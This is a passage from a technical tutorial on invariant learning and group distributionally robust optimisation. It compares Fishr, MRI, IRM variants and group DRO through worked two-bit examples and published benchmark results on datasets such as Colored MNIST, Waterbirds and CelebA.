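(1/E) Σ ‖v_e − v‖².

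Fishr's matching of gradient variances across environments includes a version of V-REx. For the bias in the network's last layer, one example's gradient is the error in its predicted probability. The average square of that gradient is the mean squared error, so matching it across environments also matches a kind of loss. The components for the other weights add further conditions. Gradient variances approximate the diagonal of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights, so Fishr also penalises differences in curvature. Two environments can have equal losses at one point but different curvature, so that a small change in the weights barely affects the loss in one and raises it substantially in the other.

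Ramé and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, using the settings the original work tuned for IRM. The last column gives the accuracy on test digits without colour.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Greyscale test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.0 | 71.0 |
| IRM | 71.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.7 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
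| Fishr, last layer only | 71.0 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Fishr, all but the last layer | 65.6 | 73.8 | 70.0 |

A network that ignored colour would score about the same in training and in testing, so the highest test accuracy is not the best evidence of invariance. The version in the last row scores eight points higher in testing, where the colours are reversed, than in training, which suggests that it learned to use colour in the opposite direction. Fishr on all the weights comes much closer to ignoring colour. For large networks, Ramé and colleagues apply the penalty only to the last layer, because storing a separate gradient for every example and every weight takes too much memory.

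*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) starts from why scalar IRM fails. With squared loss, full IRM requires the average label to be o whenever the predictor outputs o, and this target is the same in every environment. Scalar IRM requires only that E[fY] = E[f²] in each environment, and both sides can change between environments. For the mixed predictor in the altered two-bit problem, both sides are 0.698 in the first training environment and 0.665 in the second.

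Their alternative, MRI, compares the environments directly. Its full form requires the average output for each label value to be the same in every environment. The practical form, MRI-v1, is

minimise (1/E) Σ R_e(f), subject to E_e[f(X)Y] being equal in all training environments.

In the two-bit problem, E[fY] is w₁a + w₂b. Only b varies, so w₂ must be zero, whatever the error rate of X1. The constraint is also linear, so it cannot have several separate solutions, as the IRMv1 conditions can. Huh and Baidya ran gradient descent from several starting points on a similar problem with one stable and one spurious feature. Every MRI-v1 run reached the correct solution, but most IRMv1 runs did not.

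MRI-v1 requires the label proportions and the distribution of the stable features to be the same in every environment. The regression problem violates this condition. E[X1 × Y] is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so MRI-v1 rejects the regression on the cause.

The table shows what each method selects in the three problems when it enforces its condition exactly and the predictor is a weighted sum of the two inputs.

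| Problem | Scalar IRM | V-REx | MRI-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits, X1 wrong 25% of the time | 0.5 × X1 | 0.5 × X1 | 0.5 × X1 |
| Two bits, X1 wrong 10% of the time | 0.625 × X1 + 0.331 × X2 | 0.8 × X1 | 0.8 × X1 |
| Regression on a cause and an effect | X1 | X2 | Always zero |

Of the three penalties, only scalar IRM solves the regression, but it fails on the second problem. V-REx and MRI-v1 make stronger assumptions about what stays the same across environments, and they work when those assumptions hold. The suitable penalty therefore depends on how the environments differ, which someone with a new dataset may not know.

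### Too few environments

The two-bit problem has one spurious feature and two environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues studied what happens when there are many spurious features. In their model, the label y is +1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise. It determines two sets of hidden features:

- The stable features z_c have a normal distribution with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², the same in every environment.
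- The spurious features z_e have a normal distribution with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², which differ between environments.

The model receives an input x = f(z_c, z_e), from which it can in principle recover both z_c and z_e. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective, not a shortage of examples.

Suppose first that f is linear, and let d_e be the number of spurious features. If there are more than d_e training environments, then, except in some degenerate cases, every useful linear predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the spurious features. If there are d_e or fewer environments and their means are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower training loss than the best stable predictor. IRM then selects such a predictor.

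An example with two spurious features shows why. Suppose each feature has a variance of 1, and their means when the label is positive are (2, 1) in one environment and (1, 2) in the other. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2 in both environments. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in both, so IRM does not reject it. In a third environment with means of (2, 2), the sum would have a mean of 4, and IRM could then reject it. No other weighted combination of the two features would pass in all three environments.

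In general, each environment adds one equation that the d_e weights in a combination of spurious features must satisfy, so a solution exists when there are d_e or fewer environments.

A spurious combination can also be much more accurate in training than the stable features. In the example, when the two labels are equally common, the sum predicts the wrong label 1.7% of the time, while a single stable feature with mean 1 and variance 1 is wrong 15.9% of the time. In a new environment with means of (−2, −1), the sum would be wrong 98.3% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that predictors using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and beat the best stable predictor when the spurious features are informative enough. In their simulations, this remained possible until the number of environments was close to the number of spurious features minus the number of stable ones.

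Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold is lower than the one in the original IRM theorem, which also counts irrelevant input dimensions. With ten stable and ten spurious features, they require 11 environments. If those 20 features were linearly mixed into 392 pixels, the original theorem would require more than 421 environments for a representation that keeps ten dimensions.

Outside this Gaussian model, scalar IRM can fail even when the number of environments passes the threshold. It fails on the altered two-bit problem, which has two environments and only one spurious feature. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all spurious features from a linear predictor if there are more environments than spurious features, whatever the shape of the noise. They again count equations, since the weights on the spurious features must cancel every difference between environments in the average of feature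 times label. With enough varied environments, only zero weights do so. MRI-v1 therefore fixes the weak constraint but does not reduce the number of environments needed.

### A predictor that changes its rule far from the training data

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that counting environments is no longer enough. They construct a predictor in three steps:

1. Draw a ball in the space of spurious features around the mean for each label in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's examples.
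2. Inside the balls, predict from the stable features alone.
3. Outside the balls, use the ERM predictor, including its weights on the spurious features.

This predictor is identical to the best stable predictor on nearly all the training data, so its IRM penalty is close to zero. If each ball has a radius of √(εd_e) and the features have a variance of 1, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most exp(−d_e × min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8). With 100 spurious features (d_e = 100) and ε = 2, this bound is about four in a million. A training set of 100,000 examples would therefore contain, on average, fewer than one example outside the balls, where the two predictors differ.

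If a new environment's mean is far enough from those of the training environments, nearly all its examples lie outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough in that environment, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

The argument extends easily to other penalties, because any method that checks a predictor only on the training environments will detect almost no fault in one that behaves correctly there. For V-REx, error rates can differ across environments only through the few examples outside the balls. If their share is p, the variance of the error rates is at most p²/4. The linear result also carries over to V-REx if the spurious features have the same variance in every environment. The combination on which IRM fails then has equal losses as well, so the V-REx penalty is zero for any λ.

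Defenders of invariant learning have several replies to these results. The most important is that the non-linear construction needs new inputs that lie far from all the training inputs. Kamath and colleagues point out that it relies on training environments that barely overlap, so a representation can in effect memorise them. In the two-bit problem, all four combinations of inputs occur in every environment, so a predictor cannot switch to another rule on any input without affecting its training loss. Colored MNIST is similar, since red and green versions of all the digits occur in training. The theorem therefore matters more when a new environment contains unfamiliar backgrounds than when it contains familiar ones in new proportions.

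A second reply is that the number of environments needed depends on the number of spurious features. If the data contain one known nuisance, such as scanner type, two or three environments may be enough for a linear predictor. For photographs, nobody knows how many independent spurious features there are, and the number could easily exceed the handful of environments in a typical dataset.

The non-linear theorem also proves only that a bad predictor exists, not that gradient descent would find it. There is no obvious reason why training would produce a network that follows the stable rule inside the balls and a different one outside. But the penalty does not exclude this predictor, so the training algorithm would have to. That would require simplicity bias to favour the stable features, and in many datasets it favours the spurious ones.

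### Several invariant predictors

Full IRM can also choose a bad predictor when the training environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor correctly. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two inputs, X1 and X2, that each take the values −1, 0 and +1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3 × X1 given X1 alone and 0.3 × X2 given X2 alone, so each input supports an invariant predictor. The effect of the two together varies between environments, so no invariant predictor can use both.

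The inputs differ in how often they are informative. X1 is zero with probability 1/3 in every environment, while X2 is zero with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ ranges from −1/6 to 1/3 depending on the environment. The predictor based on X1 has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the one based on X2 has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the predictor based on X2. In an environment with θ close to 1/3, X2 is almost always zero and the loss approaches 0.5, the same as for always predicting zero. A blood test that means the same thing in every hospital would cause this problem if some hospitals rarely ordered it.

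One could require the joint distribution of the label and the features to be the same in every environment, which would exclude X2 here. Kamath and colleagues consider this too strict in general. No predictor can meet the condition if the disease is more common in one hospital than another.

They also ask when a relation that is invariant in training stays invariant elsewhere. Gradual change between environments does not guarantee this. In their counterexample, the error rate of X1 stays at 10% over a continuous range of training environments but changes beyond it. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the environment's parameters, however, their values in any small region determine them everywhere. Full IRM can then identify all the invariant predictors from almost any two environments, provided the number of possible inputs is finite. This is consistent with the threshold of Rosenfeld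 and colleagues, which applies to normally distributed features that can take infinitely many values.

### Stable features that determine the label

The examples so far have some noise in the relation between the stable feature and the label. Without that noise, the invariance constraint can become useless. Suppose that X1 always equals Y in the two-bit problem. The rule "predict the sign of X1 + 0.5 × X2" then makes no errors in either training environment, because X1 outweighs X2. If the loss counts classification errors, a rule with no errors is optimal in both environments, so it satisfies the constraint.

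The rule is harmless as long as X2 is +1 or −1. But if X2 measures colour strength and a new environment has stronger colours, with values of +3 and −3, the rule fails whenever the colour disagrees with the label. Neither the ERM nor the IRM objective favours the rule based on X1 alone, since both rules are perfect on the training data.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) adds a condition to choose between them. Among the predictors that satisfy the invariance constraint and fit the training data, it selects the one whose representation has the lowest entropy, the average number of bits needed to record its value. X1 takes two equally likely values and has an entropy of 1 bit. The sum X1 + 0.5 × X2 takes four values and has an entropy of 1.61 bits in the pooled training data, so the method chooses X1. Entropy is hard to calculate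 for a neural network, so the practical version penalises the variance of the learned features instead.

The entropy condition cannot replace the invariance constraint. With the original 25% noise, X1 and X2 each have an entropy of 1 bit, and X2 predicts the training labels better than X1 does. Only comparing environments reveals that X2 is spurious.

Huh and Baidya compared the combined method with MRI-v1 on images in which a coarse wave pattern was the stable feature and a fine one was spurious. The combined method did much worse. However, they set the coarse pattern to match the label in only 75% of the images and made it random in the rest, and the entropy condition was not designed for that case.

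A related problem arises when a network fits every training example, even if the labels are noisy, because the IRMv1 penalty approaches zero as the training loss does.

### Finite samples and unstable training

All the theorems above assume exact knowledge of each environment's distribution. In a finite sample, no relation is exactly the same in two environments, so a strict constraint would reject even the stable predictor. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three two-bit environments in which X1 is wrong 25% of the time. To imitate sampling noise, they changed its error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and made similarly small changes to those of X2. The best multiplier for a predictor based on X1 is then 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498 in the three environments. No single multiplier is best in all three, and scalar IRM returns the predictor that always outputs zero.

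IRMv1 tolerates some noise because it penalises violations of invariance instead of forbidding them. In the same example, its solutions with and without noise were similar when the penalty weight λ was small, but at some larger value the solution with noise switched abruptly to zero. The weight therefore has to be large enough to suppress the spurious feature but small enough, given the amount of data, to avoid this switch. Kamath and colleagues suggest that λ should grow with the sample size at an appropriate rate. They also propose accepting any classifier whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the best one in each environment, but leave open how to train a network under that condition.

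Optimisation can lead to the same useless solution. Huh and Baidya trained IRMv1 and MRI-v1 in two ways. The usual *penalty method* puts a large weight on the squared constraint violations. The *augmented Lagrangian method* also adds a linear term, λ·c, where c is the vector of current violations. The multipliers λ accumulate the remaining violations during training, so the weight on the squared term can stay moderate, at around 10. The table gives the test results for Colored MNIST and a variant with less label noise.

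| Method | Test loss | Test accuracy (%) | Test loss, less noise | Test accuracy, less noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.44 | 10 | 0.73 | 80 |
| IRMv1, penalty method | 0.69 | 23 | 0.69 | 52 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.69 | 66 | 0.47 | 91 |
| MRI-v1, penalty method | 0.66 | 63 | 0.40 | 86 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.64 | 65 | 0.29 | 90 |

A model that gives both classes a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. With the penalty method, IRMv1 had this loss in training as well, so the networks had shrunk their outputs almost to zero. On the standard dataset, their accuracy was still 73% in training and 23% in the test environment, which suggests that the signs of the outputs mostly depended on the colour.

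The augmented Lagrangian method raised the test accuracy of IRMv1 from 23% to 66% without changing the invariance condition, so much of IRMv1's poor performance in this experiment came from the optimiser. MRI-v1 retains an advantage only in loss. Huh and Baidya explain this with the two-bit version, in which every predictor that gives more weight to X1 than to X2 has the same accuracy. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a predictor has stopped using X2 or just uses it less than X1. The difference matters when someone uses the predicted probabilities, for example to decide which patients need a second scan.

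*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* removes the penalty. Each environment has its own classifier, and the model's prediction is the average of their outputs. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to lower the loss of the averaged prediction in its own environment. It stops at a Nash equilibrium, where changing any one classifier alone would not lower the loss in its environment.

Suppose that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Then the averaged classifier at an equilibrium is optimal in every environment, because changing one classifier can turn the average into any other allowed classifier. Under this condition, the equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors. The result holds for non-linear classifiers, so the game also avoids the weakness of the fixed scalar classifier. The paper reports accuracy similar to or better than IRMv1's, with much less variation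 between runs.

But the game may have no equilibrium. In the original two-bit example, if the representation keeps both bits and both are +1, the best average of the two classifiers' outputs is 0.929 in one environment and 0.846 in the other. If the classifiers respond to each other exactly, each round raises the first one's output by 0.165 and lowers the second one's by the same amount, without end. The paper's proof that the representation can stay fixed at the raw input covers only invariant predictors whose representation loses no information. Discarding X2 loses information, so the game still needs either a way to find a suitable representation or a limit on the classifiers.

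These methods also need overlap between environments, which a better optimiser cannot supply. Huh and Baidya found that neither IRMv1 nor MRI-v1 significantly outperformed ERM on VLCS, which combines photographs from four collections, or on Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife pictures from cameras at different locations. They suggest that the image styles and backgrounds in these datasets overlap too little for an invariance condition to carry over to a new source.

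## Fixed group weights and group distributionally robust optimisation

If the spurious feature is recorded for every training example, giving the rare groups more influence on training is more direct than comparing environments.

### Weights inversely proportional to group size

The simplest version multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, so that every group contributes equally to the total. In the pooled data of the two-bit example, each majority group holds 42.5% of the examples and each minority group 7.5%. Equal groups would hold 25% each, so the weights are 0.25/0.425 ≈ 0.59 for majority examples and 0.25/0.075 ≈ 3.33 for minority examples.

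The table shows the effect of weighting on the two cases in which the stable bit X1 is +1. The second and third columns give the probability of each pair of inputs for each label before weighting, and the next two give it after.

| Inputs | Y = +1 | Y = −1 | Y = +1, weighted | Y = −1, weighted | Average label, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = +1, X2 = +1 | 0.6375 | 0.0375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
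| X1 = +1, X2 = −1 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The average label is now 0.5 when X1 is 1 and, by symmetry, −0.5 when X1 is −1, whatever the value of X2. Weighted ERM therefore returns 0.5 × X1, the same predictor that IRM selects, but has no penalty weight to tune.

This works because X1 is equally reliable in all four groups. If waterbirds were harder to recognise against a forest than against a lake, the best prediction would still depend on the background after balancing. The weights must also depend on the group, not just the label. In the two-bit example, the two labels are already equally common, so weights that balance only the labels would all be 1 and leave the ERM predictor unchanged.

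Sampling every group equally often has the same effect on average as multiplying the losses. Subsampling discards examples until the groups are equal in size. With unlimited data it would also give 0.5 × X1, but the smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so subsampling keeps 224 of the 4,795 training images.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Equal group weights suit the two-bit example because all four groups are equally hard for a predictor that ignores X2. In real data some groups are harder than others, and one of them may keep a high loss even when it counts as much as the rest. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training instead. Its objective is to

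minimise max L_g(θ) over the model parameters θ,

where L_g is the average loss in group g and the maximum is over the groups. Sagawa and colleagues rewrite this as

minimise over θ the maximum over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ),

where the group weights q_g are non-negative and sum to 1. For any given model, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group, so the two objectives are equal. The second form also makes clear what the method protects against, which is every possible mixture of the groups.

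Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with the same probability for each, and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, multiplied by the group's weight.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which selected the group with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable. The gradual update adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

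The weights are easier to calculate by hand if we update them all at once from the groups' average losses, as in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Suppose training starts from the ERM predictor in the two-bit example, with a weight of 0.25 on each group and η = 1.

| | Each majority group | Each minority group |
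|---|---|---|
| Loss of the ERM predictor | 0.065 | 1.087 |
| Exponential of the loss | 1.067 | 2.966 |
| 0.25 × exponential | 0.267 | 0.742 |
| New weight, after dividing by the sum of 2.016 | 0.132 | 0.368 |

The ERM predictor outputs 0.889 when both bits are +1 and −0.308 when only X1 is +1. The gradients of the newly weighted loss with respect to these two outputs are 0.325 and −0.676. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step changes the outputs to 0.726 and 0.030. The second output has changed sign, so the predictor now follows X1 in every case. The minority groups' loss falls from 1.087 to 0.725, while the majority groups' loss rises from 0.065 to 0.161.

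The minority groups still have the higher loss, so the next update raises their weights again, to 0.415 each. After a few more rounds, the predictor uses X2 in the opposite direction and the majority groups have the higher loss, so their weights rise instead. With these step sizes, the oscillations shrink and the weights settle at 0.25 per group.

The step size η controls how sharply the weights change. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes exponential weights as a smooth version of picking the worst group. As η grows, all the weight moves to the worst group, while a smaller η spreads the weight over groups that are nearly as bad. With η = 0.1, the first update above would change the weights only to 0.237 and 0.263.

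Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, the expected error of the parameters averaged over T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The bound grows slightly faster than the number of groups. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) improves the rate by treating training as a game between two players, one choosing the model and the other choosing the group weights. Neither guarantee covers neural networks, because their losses are non-convex.

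Whether fixed weights can replace group DRO also depends on convexity. In the convex case, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the group DRO solution is always a minimiser of the weighted loss for some fixed weights. In the two-bit example these are the inverse-frequency weights, but finding the right weights generally requires solving the group DRO problem first.

When the loss is non-convex, there may be no fixed group weights that reproduce the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and one parameter. One parameter value gives a loss of 0.6 on both points, while two other values each give a low loss on one point and a loss of 1.0 on the other. Group DRO selects the first value, but under any fixed weighting, one of the other two has a lower average loss. With equal weights, for instance, losses of 0 and 1.0 average 0.5, which is less than 0.6.

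### The choice of groups

The groups in the calculation above combine the label with the value of X2. With these groups, the group DRO solution is exactly 0.5 × X1. This is also the weighted ERM solution above, so it minimises the average loss over the four groups, at 0.375. Its loss is 0.375 in every group, and no other predictor can have a lower worst-group loss, because the worst group's loss is always at least the average.

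If the groups are instead the two training environments, group DRO gives a very different predictor, which follows X2 whenever the bits disagree. X2 is wrong 10% of the time in the first environment and 20% in the second. The best predictor for the second environment outputs 0.846 when both bits are +1 and −0.143 when only X1 is. Its loss is 0.264 in that environment and 0.182 in the first. No predictor has a lower loss in the second environment, so this one minimises the worst-case loss and is the group DRO solution. In the reversed environment, where X2 is wrong 90% of the time, 90% of its predictions have the wrong sign and its loss is 0.834, compared with 0.985 for ERM.

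This is an instance of the proposition by Arjovsky and colleagues that robust training over environments leads to a stationary point of a weighted average of the environments' losses, here with weights 0 and 1. Other weights would not help, because X2 has an error rate between 10% and 20% in any mixture of the two environments and so remains a better predictor than X1. The proposition also covers objectives that subtract a fixed baseline from each environment's loss, so baselines would not help either.

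The four label-by-feature groups span a much larger set of mixtures. Raising the minority groups' share to 90% produces the reversed environment, even though no training environment resembles it. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) note in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that Krueger and colleagues, who proposed V-REx, extended the set differently, by allowing negative weights. In the two-bit example, weights of −7 and 8 on the two training environments would also give an X2 error rate of 90%.

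Group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy even when the groups are based on a proxy for the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues showed this in a further test on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature. They withheld the gender labels and instead formed 64 groups from the hair label, a related attribute (wearing lipstick) and four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. The proxy needs to be closely related to the spurious feature, because groups based only on smiling, for example, would not separate blond men from blond women.

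### Results on the standard datasets

Sagawa and colleagues trained standard image networks on Waterbirds and CelebA and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They compared three settings: training with default settings until the network fits nearly every training example, training with a penalty on large weights that is 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong as the default, and stopping after one pass through the images or three through the sentences. A stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI. All figures are test accuracies in per cent.

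| Dataset | Setting | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Default | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
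| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Default | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With default settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and little on MultiNLI, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group for the weights to act on. Waterbirds is a partial exception, with a gain of 17 points.

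Regularisation (the strong penalty or early stopping) prevents the network from fitting every training example, and ERM and group DRO leave different examples unfitted. With early stopping on CelebA, ERM correctly classified only 14.2% of the training examples in its worst group, compared with 85.1% for group DRO. Group DRO's average accuracy was between 0.6 and 2.8 points lower than ERM's at the same stopping time.

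Small groups pose a further problem because a network's training loss on them predicts its test loss poorly. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group but by only 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, which they chose for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The smaller group's training loss must therefore be lower than the larger group's for their adjusted losses to be equal.

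The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points. Setting C = 4 overcompensated on Waterbirds, improving performance on the small groups but worsening it on the large ones.

The ERM figures under early stopping are a weak baseline, because stopping after one pass suits group DRO much better than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues also searched over the penalty and stopping time separately for each method, and included a method that samples all groups equally often. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the comparison with a wider search of 50 random combinations of settings per method and dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy in both studies.

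| Study | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | ERM | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Equal sampling of groups | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Equal sampling of groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
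| Idrissi and colleagues | Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 |

Better tuning shrank group DRO's advantage over ERM from 28 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. Group DRO was also not significantly better than the two simple ways of balancing the groups, either on these two image datasets or on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments. On CivilComments, group DRO reached 69.9% and equal sampling reached 72.0%.

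On MultiNLI, by contrast, group DRO kept a lead of about 10 points over ERM in both studies, and neither form of balancing came close to matching it. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal sampling overemphasised the rare group to the detriment of the others. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the dataset is the reason, since negation words, which appear in about 7% of the training sentences, help the classifier in only a small share of cases. When groups differ this much in both size and difficulty, size alone is a poor basis for choosing their weights.

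Much of the benefit of group labels came from using them to choose the settings. Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings for every method in this comparison, including ERM, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they used average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that group DRO requires a group label for every training example as well as every validation example.

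### Noisy groups and pessimism

Group DRO can also put too much weight on a group whose loss is high for reasons no model can change. If many labels in a group are wrong, for example, its loss and weight stay high. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example. One source of data always produces the value 0.1, while another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The task is to choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate of both means. An estimate's regret on a source is its squared error there minus the smaller of the two estimates' errors on that source.

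| Estimate | Error on the constant source | Error on the noisy source | Worst error | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Group DRO chooses 0.6 over 0.3 because it reduces the worst error from 0.29 to 0.26, although 0.3 is much closer to the first mean and only slightly further from the second. Most of the error on the noisy source is unavoidable, since even predicting its true mean gives an error of 0.25. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the worst regret instead, which selects 0.3.

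Agarwal and Zhang show that minimising the worst regret can also lead to a bad choice. Suppose that three models have losses of 0.5, 0.51 and 0 on one source, and 0.9, 0.4 and 1.0 on another. Because the third model has no loss on the first source, the regrets of the first two models there are 0.5 and 0.51. Minimising the worst regret therefore selects the first model, despite its loss of 0.9 on the second source. Group DRO selects the second model, which seems the better choice.

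Using regret in practice requires knowing the lowest achievable loss for each group. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) estimates it by running a separate optimisation for every group alongside the main one. Using regret can help when the groups are hospitals or other sources, but it makes little difference for label-by-feature groups. All the examples in such a group share a label, so a model that always outputs that label has no loss on them, which makes the lowest achievable loss zero and regret equal to loss.

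*Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) considers robustness to all distributions within a given distance of the training data, rather than to mixtures of groups. It proves that noise in the target can give the solution with the lowest worst-case loss much higher regret than the best possible solution. ERM does worse still, with unbounded regret in that setting.

A second objection is that group DRO optimises for a test set made up entirely of the worst group, which may never occur. In the two-bit example, 0.5 × X1 is 75% accurate in every environment, but the ERM predictor would be 85% accurate if the test data had the same proportions as the pooled training data. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* includes one compromise, minimising the average loss of the k worst groups. Setting k to 1 gives group DRO, and setting it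 to the number of groups gives inverse-frequency weights.

Another compromise, which the general formulation of Jo and colleagues allows, is to limit how far the group proportions can move from those in training. Suppose the minority share in the two-bit example were known never to exceed 30%. The best predictor would then output 0.75 when both bits are +1 and 0.125 when only X1 is +1. It makes the same classifications as 0.5 × X1 but uses X2 to adjust its confidence, and its worst loss over the permitted range is 0.328 instead of 0.375. Jo and colleagues set no such limit in their experiments, because the problems they study usually come with no reliable information about the proportions at test time.

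### Changes within small groups

Group DRO allows group proportions to change between training and testing but assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. With only 56 waterbirds on land, the training sample may not represent that group well. The C/√n_g adjustment raises the weight of such a group but adds no new images to it.

Jo and colleagues address this with a *hierarchical ambiguity set*, a two-level set of possible test distributions. The group proportions can take any values, as in group DRO, and the examples within each group can also move by up to ε/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. They measure this movement in the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, where a small movement is more likely to correspond to a meaningful change than in pixel space. For Waterbirds, the limit is about eight times larger for waterbirds on land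 than for landbirds on land.

During training, the algorithm moves an example's features one step in the direction that increases the loss, shortening the step if it exceeds the limit. It then uses the changed features in place of the originals in the usual updates of the group weights and the model. Unlike the C/√n_g adjustment, this changes the examples that the last layer learns from, not just their weights.

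To test the method, Jo and colleagues made the minority group differ between training and test data. In Colored MNIST, they rotated the minority group's test digits by 90 degrees. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wore glasses only in the test set. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. The unshifted Waterbirds figures use corrected labels, because the original dataset lists three landbird species as waterbirds.

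| Dataset | Group DRO | Hierarchical set |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| Colored MNIST, shifted | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | 94.1 | 95.1 |
| Waterbirds, shifted | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| CelebA, shifted | 59.8 | 72.1 |

The clearest gain is on shifted CelebA, where group DRO lost almost 30 points because of the glasses and the hierarchical method lost 18. On shifted Colored MNIST, group DRO's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so the six-point difference is uncertain. The extra protection lowered average accuracy on shifted CelebA by about one point.

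Konti and colleagues combine the same two kinds of robustness, but they alter the inputs and penalise large changes instead of setting a fixed limit. They tested their method on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They divided about 47,600 people into six groups by race and income, and changed the distribution of education levels between training and testing. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 56% for group DRO and 61% for their method. Over ten runs, the standard deviation was 4 points for group DRO and 6 for their method, so the improvement over group DRO is less certain than the improvement over ERM. A version that allowed changes to the inputs but ignored the groups reached only 3%, because the large groups still dominated its loss.

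Worst-group training is also harder to make private, because it increases the influence of people in small or difficult groups, while differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) tries to reconcile the two by adapting how often each group is sampled and how strictly gradients are capped during training.

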